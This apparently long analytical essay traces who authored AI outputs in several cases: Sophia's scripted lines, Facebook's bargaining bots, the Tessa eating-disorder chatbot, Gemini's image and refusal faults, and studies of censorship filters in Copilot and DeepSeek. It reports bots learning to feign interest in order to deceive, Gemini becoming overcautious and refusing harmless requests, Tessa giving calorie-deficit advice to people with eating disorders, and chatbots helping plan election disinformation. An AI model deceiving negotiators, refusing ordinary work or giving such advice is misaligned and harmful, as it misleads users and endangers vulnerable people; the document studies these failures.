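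Sophia combined learned parts with dialogue written mostly by people. The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) lists face tracking, emotion recognition and movements generated by neural networks, but reports that most of the dialogue came from a simple decision tree. The learned software helped the robot look attentive.

Goertzel gave further details about particular appearances to Quartz and in Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*.

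| Appearance | Control system | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at the United Nations, 2017 | Script | Goertzel, in Business Insider |
| Conversation with Arnold Schwarzenegger in Ukraine, 2017 | Rehearsed script | Riccio |
| *The Tonight Show*, 2017 | Probably the chatbot | Quartz |
| Conversations with journalists | Usually the chatbot | Goertzel, in Business Insider |
| Research conference on general AI, 2016 | OpenCog, with language models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels | Goertzel |

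These are the makers' accounts or reporters' inferences from those accounts, and no logs confirm them. A single event could also mix the categories. Riccio reports that about 90% of events were scripted at first, and that the robot later moved between script and chatbot. Hanson Robotics' own page, *Sophia*, describes a hybrid mode in which writers supply some lines and people help steer the conversation. To attribute a sentence from such an event, an investigator would need to know who wrote it and whether a person selected it at that moment.

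### The "destroy humans" reply

Some reporters treated the CNBC reply as a disclosure. TheBlaze's *'I Will Destroy Humans'* (2016) described the robot as having "admitted to wanting to destroy humans". Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to “Destroy All Humans”* presented the answer as evidence of the android's intelligence.

Riccio says that Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first character writers, wrote "Okay, I want to destroy humans" and several similar remarks early in the character's development. According to Riccio, the remarks were designed to draw media attention, and they did. This is the best available evidence of authorship, but it has weaknesses. Riccio rejoined the company two years after the interview, cites a writing-team document from 2017, and gives slightly different wording from redOrbit's.

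Neither Riccio nor Goertzel says which control system was running that day. If it was the timeline editor, Hanson knew what was coming and his "Please say no" was part of the act. If it was the chatbot, the words "destroy humans" may have been enough to trigger the reply, whatever else he said. "Okay. I will" is a more natural response to an order than to a question about what someone wants, which hints that a template may have accepted the request and copied the rest of the sentence from Hanson's words, as ELIZA's templates did. Asking the same software whether it wanted to destroy something else, such as furniture, would have tested this. In either case, the sentence isn't evidence that Sophia wanted to destroy humans. OpenCog, or the chatbot, which sometimes generated replies or took them from online sources, might have produced the sentence without a company writer composing it or its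 template, but Riccio's account makes that unlikely.

Later answers to the same question were much friendlier. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards (2017) asked the robot unplanned questions at a technology conference in Lisbon. When asked whether it had once said it would kill all humans, the robot claimed to have "only the purest altruistic intentions", which Edwards called an improvement on its earlier position. But when asked how it learned things, it asked for an opinion on the Bitcoin bubble. This may be because, according to Quartz, cryptocurrency prices were among the online data that could influence the chatbot's choice of line.

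Sophia's apparent opinions changed because the writers continued to revise these answers. For a 2018 economic summit in Beijing, they gave the robot the line "Oh, that question again!" as its answer to a question about taking over the world. They also added material on human rights and social justice after Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen in October 2017 and the company faced criticism for accepting.

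### Critics and Hanson's defense

On *The Tonight Show*, Jimmy Fallon asked whether Sophia was "basically alive", and Hanson agreed that it was. The Verge called the claim "grossly misleading". In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, responded to another Business Insider interview with the robot by calling it "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and accused the publication of being complicit in a scam. A reply posted on Sophia's Twitter account said that the robot was "a bit hurt". The Daily Dot reported that LeCun answered, "It's not hurt. It's a puppet", and Techyes pointed out that a human had written the tweet from Sophia's account.

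Goertzel told Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and that Facebook's own systems were not close either. He admitted to The Verge that it was "not ideal" for people to think Sophia was. But he expected human-level AI within five to ten years, and thought it a smaller error to believe it already existed than to believe it never would. He also acknowledged that publicity helps a startup. Riccio puts Sophia's fee at $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance.

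Hanson defended the robot as a work of art. In 2018 remarks quoted by Riccio, he said that a character restricted to what robots can do today "won't be able to deliver the truth", and described Sophia as "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". This defense has some merit, since scripting a character is not in itself fraud, and the company's website does disclose that writers contribute to Sophia's lines. But theater audiences know that they are watching a play, and Hanson did not tell Fallon's audience that "basically alive" was part of the fiction. Even the website's disclosure is written in Sophia's voice, on a page that also suggests the robot may have "a rudimentary form of consciousness".

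LeCun's word "puppet" fits Sophia's scripted speeches better than its chatbot. Goertzel wrote that he and Hanson preferred to appear with Sophia when they could not predict its next line. A line could surprise them even if a colleague had written it months earlier.

### Facebook's bargaining game

LeCun's own laboratory had been the subject of a misleading story a few months before. Its researchers, working with colleagues at Georgia Tech, had trained chatbots to bargain. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of values that makes the whole collection worth 10 points. In one game, a bot valued the single book at 6 points, the single hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. Its human opponent valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The players exchange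 messages and then separately record the deal. Both score zero if their records conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

The researchers paid people to play the game online and collected 5,808 dialogues. They first trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues by predicting each word from the words before it and the player's values. The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it compromised too readily.

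They then used reinforcement learning to improve its scores. The model played thousands of games against another model, and after each game the training program made its words more or less likely in future, depending on the result. The credit for the word at position t in a dialogue of length T was

0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the model's score in that game and μ is its average score so far. Suppose the average is 5 and the model scores 8. A word at the very end receives a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier receives about 1.8, so the program makes both more likely. If the model scores 2 instead, the credits are negative and the program makes the same words less likely.

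### Why the language drifted, and what kept it in place

The bots start out using English because they learned by imitating people, but nothing in this formula rewards them for keeping it. A message helps if it leads to a good deal, and only the other bot has to interpret it. Suppose one bot happens to repeat "to me" several times, the other concedes the balls, and both score above their averages. If both models are learning, the program makes the first more likely to repeat the phrase and the second more likely to concede. Over many games, the pair can develop habits that lead to good deals between them but mean nothing to a person.

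Lewis and colleagues found that updating both models "led to divergence from human language". They therefore trained only one and kept the other fixed after it had learned to imitate people. The learning bot had to write messages that a model of human players could respond to. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also made one update on the human dialogues, which pulled the wording back toward English. They did not report results for each measure alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

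Together the measures kept the bots intelligible. Lewis and colleagues had them bargain with people who had been told that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize they were bargaining with bots. The bots still diverged somewhat from human messages after reinforcement learning, when perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts those messages, was 5.86, up from 5.47 after imitation. The researchers cautioned that this might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

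Training against a frozen partner had the side effect that the reinforcement-trained bot did better against that partner than against people. It beat the partner by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged only 4.3, less than the imitation model's 4.7, because more people walked away without a deal. Lewis and colleagues noticed that bots trained for points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on humans.

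Another version of the bot added a planning routine in ordinary program code. Before each message, the routine drew ten candidates from the model, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score. When also trained with reinforcement learning, this version outscored its human opponents by 4.6 to 4.2, although only 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal. Lewis and colleagues also found bots feigning interest in worthless objects so that they could "concede" them later, and wrote that the bots had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". The researchers had written the score that rewarded this bluff and, in some versions, the routine that searched for messages with higher expected scores, but they had not scripted the bluff itself.

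### The shutdown story

The paper appeared in June 2017. The alarming coverage followed in late July, after Facebook gave some of the drifted dialogue to Fast Company's design site. Comic Sands reproduced lines in which a bot called Alice wrote "Balls have a ball to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". IBTimes UK said in *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* that the software had found a quicker way to communicate. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) names the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph among the papers that covered the story.

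Some of the alarming articles also included the explanation. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quoted Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's coauthors, as saying that there was "no reward to sticking to English language". On July 31 Batra published a post criticizing the coverage. According to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017), he wrote that nothing alarming was taking place in the research. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said the researchers intervened because they had not set out to study a private language and it was affecting the experiment. The fact-checking site BOOM concluded that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots and had not shut the program down.

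The phrase "shut down" had a small basis in fact, because the researchers did abandon the setup in which both bots learned. But they then continued the project and published its results weeks before the headlines, and that timing is strong evidence against an emergency.

The claim that the bots invented a language is harder to assess. Batra's suggestion that agents could turn repeated words into a code is plausible, but confirming it would require showing that changing the number of repetitions changed the deal in a consistent way, and the paper reports no such test. Some of the strings may have been meaningless patterns that did not lower the score. The idea that the bots wanted to save time has less support, because the reward contained no bonus for short messages and repeating "to me" made messages longer.

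The reward placed no limits on the bots' wording, so they had none to escape. The drift was an unintended result of training. A developer could call that losing control, but here the newspapers made the claim and the developers denied it. Their denial is unusually easy to check because the paper gives the reward formula and the training procedure, and the researchers released their code and data. Companies have rarely published as much when training has had unwanted effects on a commercial chatbot, as it later did on ChatGPT.

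## The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, 2022–2023

On May 30, 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it had taken its chatbot Tessa offline. Tessa had given weight-loss advice to people who said they had eating disorders. University researchers had designed it to send only prewritten replies, but Cass, the company that operated it, had later added a generative model, which composes new replies. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said its contract with NEDA covered it.

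Tessa depended on a charity, a company and a university team, and their accounts conflict. They also disagree about an earlier message that recommended "healthy" snacks. Cass called that message prewritten, but nobody has publicly admitted to writing it. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the researchers who trained the bots noticed the drift themselves and published the details.

### A prevention course in prewritten replies

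Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that created Tessa. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the team began after receiving money from NEDA in 2018. Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, with an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the media, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. The chatbot ran on software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. It was intended for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

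*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) describes a trial of 700 high-risk women, randomly assigned to the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the chatbot group, a small effect. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in that group. Changes in depression, anxiety and belief in thinness as an ideal did not differ between the groups.

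Tessa's developers found several very bad replies, which an average benefit does not rule out. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviews six months of transcripts, with up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa sent a prewritten reply calling it "awesome" that the user could recognize a moment of confidence. Another user, asked for a small healthy-eating goal, typed "Don't eat." Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work".

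These failures occurred because the writers had expected a suitable answer and prepared praise for it, which the program sent whatever the user typed. The team later replaced the praise in the second reply with thanks for thinking about the question, but as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the new reply still did not address the plan to stop eating.

Even this version was not purely scripted. X2AI's software used what Chan and colleagues call a proprietary AI algorithm to judge whether a comment was positive, negative or unclear, so that Tessa could give a suitable prewritten reply. Keywords could also activate parts of X2AI's wider platform. When one user wrote about "hurting myself" with negative conversations about body image, a crisis module asked about suicidal thoughts and then trapped the user in a loop. The researchers turned off most of these triggers but kept the crisis module,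 and they called the result "a hybrid model".

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence that it was never truly rule-based. Tessa did contain an AI component, but the replies don't show this, because a fixed line sent to everyone will inevitably reach some people it doesn't suit. The researchers behind Tessa used the AI component partly to prevent that.

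### The question-and-answer upgrade

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told The Wall Street Journal that later in 2022 the company added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023). In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he described a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI.

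In the tested version, a question mark could already trigger a function from X2AI's platform for recognizing questions. In the examples that Chan and colleagues published, Tessa usually responded to an unexpected question by replying that it had no answer yet. The upgrade may have replaced those replies with generated answers without changing the course. If so, anyone who checked only the eight conversations would not have seen the change.

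The trial had not tested the upgraded version of Tessa, which produced some of its replies in a different way. Sharp and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume a chatbot will produce the same results after a software upgrade.

### The advice in May 2023

In March 2023 NEDA told the staff of its telephone and online helpline, who had just unionized, that it would close the service and move to Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, heard about the plan and tried the chatbot over the Memorial Day weekend. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its answer mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it produced ten tips.

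According to Michigan Public, Tessa went on to tell Maxwell that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. Maxwell recounted in The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) that when she replied that she had used calipers during her eating disorder, Tessa suggested where to buy them.

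Maxwell told Yahoo Life (*An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice*, 2023) that when she asked whether the tips would help her lose weight, Tessa responded with its description of the Body Positive program. That response sounds like the old script. If so, one conversation contained text from both sources, with no indication to the user of which was which.

NEDA at first denied Maxwell's account. Sarah Chase, its vice president of communications, called it "a flat out lie" in a comment on Maxwell's post, then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. Others soon got similar results. The Daily Dot's *'This robot causes harm'* (2023) describes how Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised against weight loss. Tessa still recommended a "healthy and sustainable" approach to losing weight,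 and when Conason asked about calories, it gave her the same deficit it had given Maxwell. It gave Jamie Drago, who works for an eating disorder treatment company, a deficit of 500 to 750 calories.

The repeated advice and varying figures fit a generative model better than a single stored reply, though a script with several versions of the advice could also have produced them. Rauws seems to have accepted that the new feature was the source, since he told The New York Times that "this feature" had departed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time.

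That percentage is hard to interpret. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Tessa received 28,000 messages over the holiday weekend, and 0.1% of those would be 28. But Rauws did not say which messages he counted or how Cass identified the bad ones. The risk to someone who asks about losing weight depends on how often such questions led to diet advice, and a percentage of all messages could make that risk look very small.

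### NEDA's account and Cass's account

NEDA's explanation changed over the following days. Thompson first spoke of a "bug", and said in Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* that NEDA had not seen "that kind of commentary" before. She then said in HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) that Tessa had been "attacked", and passed on Cass's claim that "bad actors" had tried to trick it. Rauws made the same claim and reported a 600% surge in traffic, but thanked people who had tested the service out of concern.

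Maxwell, Conason and Drago reported asking Tessa questions that an ordinary visitor to an eating disorder charity might ask, and Conason told the chatbot exactly why weight-loss advice would be dangerous for her. Other visitors may well have tried to trick Tessa, but that does not explain the replies these three received.

By June, Thompson was blaming Cass. She wrote to NPR that nobody had told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA "would not have approved them". Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract.

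Statements from May support Thompson's claim that NEDA did not know. Chase had told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", and Fitzsimmons-Craft had told NPR that it could not "go off the rails". They would have been foolish to promise this to journalists if they had known about the generative feature. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson also quotes Rauws, the head of Cass, as saying that the company was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. If the quotation is accurate, he was still calling Tessa closed months after Cass had added the generative feature.

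Rauws offered one piece of evidence on the other side, saying that earlier in 2023 NEDA had notified Cass of an answer that fell outside its guidelines, and that the generative feature had produced it. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant, and Rauws declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. Even if he is right, NEDA could have reported the answer without realizing that a model had composed it. Cass's reply to NEDA would be more informative than the complaint, because it might have mentioned the new feature.

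The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. A contract can allow a vendor to upgrade its software without requiring it to explain each upgrade, so Cass may have been entitled to make the change even if NEDA didn't know about it. But Thompson told TheWrap that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". If the contract contains that restriction, Rauws is wrong. The contract and Cass's notices to NEDA could settle most of this dispute, though legal responsibility for Tessa's statements is a separate matter.

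### The "healthy snack" message

NEDA had received a complaint about Tessa seven months before Maxwell's. In October 2022, it forwarded screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran the Multi-Service Eating Disorders Association in Massachusetts. Tessa had told Ostroff to find healthy snacks she liked, such as fruit, and to choose one "instead of an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Dividing food into healthy and unhealthy can encourage the rigid rules that people with eating disorders already impose on themselves. Ostroff considered the message a clear example of "diet culture".

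The message quickly disappeared from Tessa after the complaint. Rauws told NPR that it was "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it, saying that it was "not part of the rule-based program we originally designed".

Both statements can be true, because Rauws identified a type of component and Fitzsimmons-Craft ruled out one group of authors. Several other people could have written the line.

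Cass is one possible source of the diet advice. Its general mental health chatbot, Tess, came with ready-made modules. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* (Dosovitsky, Pineda and colleagues, 2020) lists one called "depression diet", with 27 messages that included eating tips. The software could also move a user to another module if it rated a different problem as more urgent. The researchers had switched off most of the outside triggers in Tessa, but a later update could have switched one back on.

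Cass's other clients wrote material too. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) reports that each organization using the platform had a login to manage its own content. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Chatbot Helpful for Teens with Obesity in Weight-Loss Program* (2019), a team at a children's health system spent two years loading Tess with hundreds of prompts and replies for adolescents with obesity and prediabetes. Advice to choose fruit over chips would have been unremarkable in that program. There is no evidence that any of the program's text reached Tessa, but the example shows how a line could be reasonable for its intended audience and harmful to another.

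NEDA may have had its own login, and Ostroff suspected that it had written the script. The research team cannot be ruled out completely either. Its course covered healthy eating, its members could edit replies without the company's help, and Fitzsimmons-Craft's denial refers to the program as "originally designed", which may not cover later edits. Rauws could also be mistaken about the script, since the generative feature arrived in 2022 too. The quick removal weakly supports his account, because deleting a stored line is easier than stopping a model from giving similar advice.

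To check Rauws's claim, an investigator could search the October 2022 script for the sentence. Finding it would confirm that it was stored there, but would not show who wrote it. To identify the author, the investigator would need an edit history showing which account added or changed each line, when, and for which client. The investigator would also need a log showing which rule sent the sentence to Ostroff, because one person may have written it and another may have made it available to NEDA's users.

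Chan and colleagues had recommended recording every change and the reason for it. During their study, the command for stopping messages failed only after the team added a reminder to the system, so a useful record has to cover triggers and settings as well as wording. It also has to include every party's edits, because the researchers' own list of changes could support their denial but could not show what Cass or NEDA had added.

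### Whether the source matters

Ostroff thinks the source of Tessa's words does not matter for the people affected. Whether a script or a generative model produced them, she said, "it's all fat-phobic". She is right about the harm. Someone recovering from an eating disorder reads the same words either way, and the scripted congratulations for "Don't eat" were at least as dangerous as the diet tips of May 2023. NEDA offered Tessa to the public and had reason to check all of its replies, scripted or generated.

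The source of a harmful reply does matter for preventing the next one. Deleting the snack message could not stop a generative model from composing other diet advice. To prevent that, Cass would have had to remove the new feature, restrict it or filter its answers. The source also affects who else may be in danger. Cass had added the feature to its other chatbots, and Sharp and colleagues ask whether the same underlying AI puts people using other health services at risk.

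Ostroff reasoned that NEDA had either written the snack script or released Tessa without testing it properly. A third possibility is that researchers tested the chatbot thoroughly and Cass changed it afterward. Testing before launch cannot catch a later change, which is one reason Chan and colleagues recommended reading transcripts regularly even after a program is finished. Their own reviews had taken no more than 60 hours over six months.

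## Hidden prompt rewriting and refusal filters, 2024–2025

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini answered requests for a picture of a pope or a Nazi officer with images of Black women. Google, which had added image generation to Gemini three weeks earlier, stopped the chatbot from producing any pictures of people. NEDA and Cass had argued over who knew about a new component in Tessa, but with Gemini, outsiders could not tell which component had gone wrong. The image model might have learned to draw such pictures, or another part of the product might have prompted it to.

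Refusals raise the same problem, because a model's trained refusal and a filter's block can look identical to the user.

### Google's explanation of the images

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnicity, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of the pope and the Nazi officer. The model had also, "over time", become much more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests.

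The word "tuning" leaves open what Google had changed. Engineers often use it for fine-tuning, but people also tune instructions and settings. When Raghavan wrote "we tuned it", "it" was the whole feature, which combined the Gemini app with a separate image model, Imagen 2. Later accounts were more specific but offered no more evidence. The Decoder (2024) described the app as tuned, while an NPR report on the site of Michigan Public (2024) described the image generator as "fine-tuned". *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) then cited NPR when giving the images as an example of fine-tuning.

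Another possibility is that Gemini rewrote requests, adding words about ethnicity or gender before passing them to Imagen 2. The public evidence for this is circumstantial. Gemini had to send some text to the image model, so it could have changed the request at that point. A rule that added such words to every request for a person would produce this kind of mistake, because it would apply regardless of the historical setting. But a model trained on deliberately varied pictures of people could make the same mistake. Raghavan's post does not mention rewriting.

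If Gemini did rewrite requests, Imagen 2 was following the rewritten text, and the images don't show how it would depict a pope from the user's own words. If Google had instead fine-tuned Imagen 2, the tendency would be in the weights and would appear even when a request reached the model unaltered. Google could have distinguished the two by sending users' exact words directly to Imagen 2 or by looking up the text the model had received, but Raghavan reports neither check.

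The growing caution is also hard to attribute to a particular component. A model snapshot does not become more cautious by itself, so if refusals increased after launch, someone at Google must have changed the weights, the instructions or a filter. Raghavan may have meant that the caution built up during development. He also called the Gemini app separate from Google's "underlying AI models", which suggests that the faults came from the product around the model, but then blamed "the model" for both.

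Raghavan was claiming only a modest loss of control when he wrote that the result "wasn't what we intended". Google did intend Gemini to vary the people in its pictures, but it failed to limit the variation to requests where it made sense.

### An audit of election questions

Stanusch and colleagues call the two kinds of refusal active and passive moderation. In active moderation, a filter added on top of the language model blocks the answer and returns a fixed message. In passive moderation, the model itself has learned to refuse through the developer's fine-tuning. A system prompt that tells the model to avoid discussing elections fits neither definition well, because the instruction is outside the weights but the model composes the refusal.

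The audit in *(S)elected Moderation*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, grew out of an investigation with the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur in the spring of 2024. In that investigation, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all helped plan disinformation campaigns for the European Parliament election. Copilot suggested the slogan "the EU wants to ban our cheese". Microsoft and Google responded by making their chatbots decline election questions, and the audit measured how consistently they did so. Most of the researchers worked at AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, or at the University of Amsterdam.

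The main tests ran in July 2024, all from Dutch internet addresses. Some used an API, which lets other companies' software call a model.

| Interface | Prompts | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot website, automated | 100 questions about the EU and US elections, each asked twice per language | 10 | Refused 1,044 of 2,000 |
| Gemini website, by hand | 20 of the same questions | 5 | Refused 98 of 100 |
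| ChatGPT website, by hand | The same 20 questions | 5 | No sign of a separate layer |
| APIs of 3 Gemini and 8 OpenAI models | 10 requests for campaign material | English | Refused 0 of 110 |

Gemini answered only two questions, both requests in German for the latest election news, and it responded with lists of mostly irrelevant links to YouTube Music. ChatGPT answered most questions in detail, but sometimes wrongly. For example, it said that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

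Copilot's refusals depended heavily on the language of the prompt. For the EU election, it refused 90% of the English prompts and 80% of the Polish ones, but only 28% of the German ones. Refusals also varied with the wording. Across five languages, Copilot refused 84% of the prompts that said "US" and 98% of those that said "US presidential".

These rates did not last. When the researchers repeated some of the EU questions three months later, Copilot refused about 30% in each of the four languages they tried, including English. They had noticed the change by chance. AlgorithmWatch, which also tested chatbots on German state elections that year, reports that its work made Copilot's safeguards substantially more reliable in German. As with Bing Chat in 2023, outsiders could not tell which part Microsoft had changed.

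### How to recognize a separate layer

Romano and colleagues found their best evidence in the code of Copilot's web page. The page put ordinary answers in an element labeled as a text block, but it put refusals in one labeled "meta-disclaimer", always with the same words: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results." This is good evidence that ordinary program code supplied the message, but weaker evidence about which component triggered the refusal. The researchers concluded that a separate classifier did, but Microsoft could also have trained the model to output a short code for forbidden topics, which the page then replaced with the disclaimer.

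Other researchers have relied on fixed wording alone to infer where a refusal came from. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They sorted the refusals into error messages, "canned" replies that recurred word for word, and "generated" replies that varied. They assumed that the errors and canned replies came from moderation rules and the generated replies from the model's training.

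That assumption can fail because a model can learn to repeat a fixed sentence. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added ten questions about Taiwan, each paired with the same refusal, to a set of 1,000 training examples. After they fine-tuned a small model on this set, it gave censored answers to 98.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Noels and colleagues would probably have classified these answers as the work of a filter.

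Variation in refusals does not show that they came from the model. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* describes ChatGPT's search feature as refusing election questions much less predictably than Copilot or Gemini. That could come from a model that picks its words partly at random, or from a filter that checks the model's draft, since the draft changes each time. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* and found that filters acting on the user's question were extremely consistent, while those acting on the reply were much less so.

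Differences in behavior between languages are also ambiguous, because either a filter or training can cause them. A filter may cover English better than German, as Existor's word lists for Cleverbot did. Trained behavior also varies by language. Naseh and colleagues translated 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's R1 model had censored in English, and the model censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but 61.2% in Farsi.

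Comparing a website with an API comes closer to a swap test, but other differences may have affected the audit's comparison. Gemini's website refused all ten requests for campaign material in April, while the API test took place in July. Google might have changed the model in between, and the website may have used a different system prompt. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) had a similar difficulty with more recent products. It found that Meta AI blocks harmful requests before the model can respond, but that the effect of such layers is "not always easy to read" when comparing ChatGPT's app with its API.

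*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions as "high risk" when the researchers used the API of its developer, Moonshot. They then sent identical requests through another company's service, which passed them to the same Moonshot system, and received an answer to every one. A filter on the direct route is therefore by far the most likely cause. One document that triggered a refusal was the annual report of the clothing company Ralph Lauren, which lists protests in Hong Kong among several disruptions to its business.

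Even when a filter is correctly identified, the topics it blocks may suggest the wrong purpose. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested OpenAI's separate moderation tool on material from Wikipedia. The tool flagged subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the one-child policy, more often than any other category. The most common reason for flagging was violence, though an observer might suspect political censorship from the topics alone.

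### DeepSeek's website

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, both as a chatbot on its website and as weights that anyone could download. Running the weights on one's own computers avoids the company's filters and system prompt, so any suppression that remains must come from the weights, provided the new setup adds no restrictions of its own.

The website clearly had a filter. When Fortune (2025) asked R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began to describe the 1989 massacre. The answer then disappeared and was replaced by "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." DW saw the same thing seconds after DeepSeek had finished an answer about Taiwan. A model that had learned to avoid these subjects would not normally write the answer first.

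Ablove and colleagues confirmed this by recording the traffic between chat services and the browser. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese, to DeepSeek and four other services. Some services sent nearly complete answers that did not remain visible in the browser. The DeepSeek tests used V3, the company's general-purpose model, with web search turned on, so the results are not directly comparable with R1's.

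Some of the suppression on DeepSeek's own service appeared to come from the model rather than a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more words related to the topic than the answer did. The paper treats this as evidence that the model itself leaves things out. Some of the difference may not be suppression, though, because a model often restates the question while reasoning and has no need to repeat it in the answer.

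### What remained in the weights

Naseh and colleagues studied the downloadable models. They collected questions on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, discarded any that three other companies' models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by construction. For a fairer measure, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% on 86. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward.

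These rates are for subjects chosen because they are sensitive, and they would be much lower for political questions in general. Even so, they show that the weights alone can produce extensive suppression. In the collected set, 97.3% of the censored replies were stock statements favorable to China, which a study that counted only refusals would have missed. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 declared that Taiwan had always been part of China.

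The result depends on which DeepSeek model a person downloads. Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 questions to V3 and to six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's answers.

| Model | Share of the 10,030 English questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100%, by selection |
| V3 | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

People who ran "DeepSeek" at home were usually running a distilled model, because V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop. Fortune found the censorship much less consistent in these small versions, which agrees with the table but does not show what happens when someone removes the website's filter from R1 itself. The blog Interconnected put the same two questions, about 1989 and about Xi Jinping, to DeepSeek on a laptop, on the company's official cloud and on another firm's servers.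 The design is good, but it cannot measure how much of the suppression is in R1's weights, because it used only two questions and the laptop probably ran a smaller model.

Later accounts have blurred the distinction between models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues as showing that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. The censorship transferred readily when Naseh and colleagues deliberately added censored examples to the training data, but it had almost vanished in DeepSeek's own distilled models.

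The closest thing to a matched comparison for the full model is a single question. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it refused in a stock sentence without any reasoning. Fortune asked the website nearly the same question, and R1 started to answer before the filter interrupted it. The hosted model thus gave more of an answer than the downloadable weights did. Chance, the wording, or a system prompt on the website might explain the difference. Subtracting the suppression in the weights from the suppression on the website therefore doesn't give the filter's share, because the model may behave differently in the two places.

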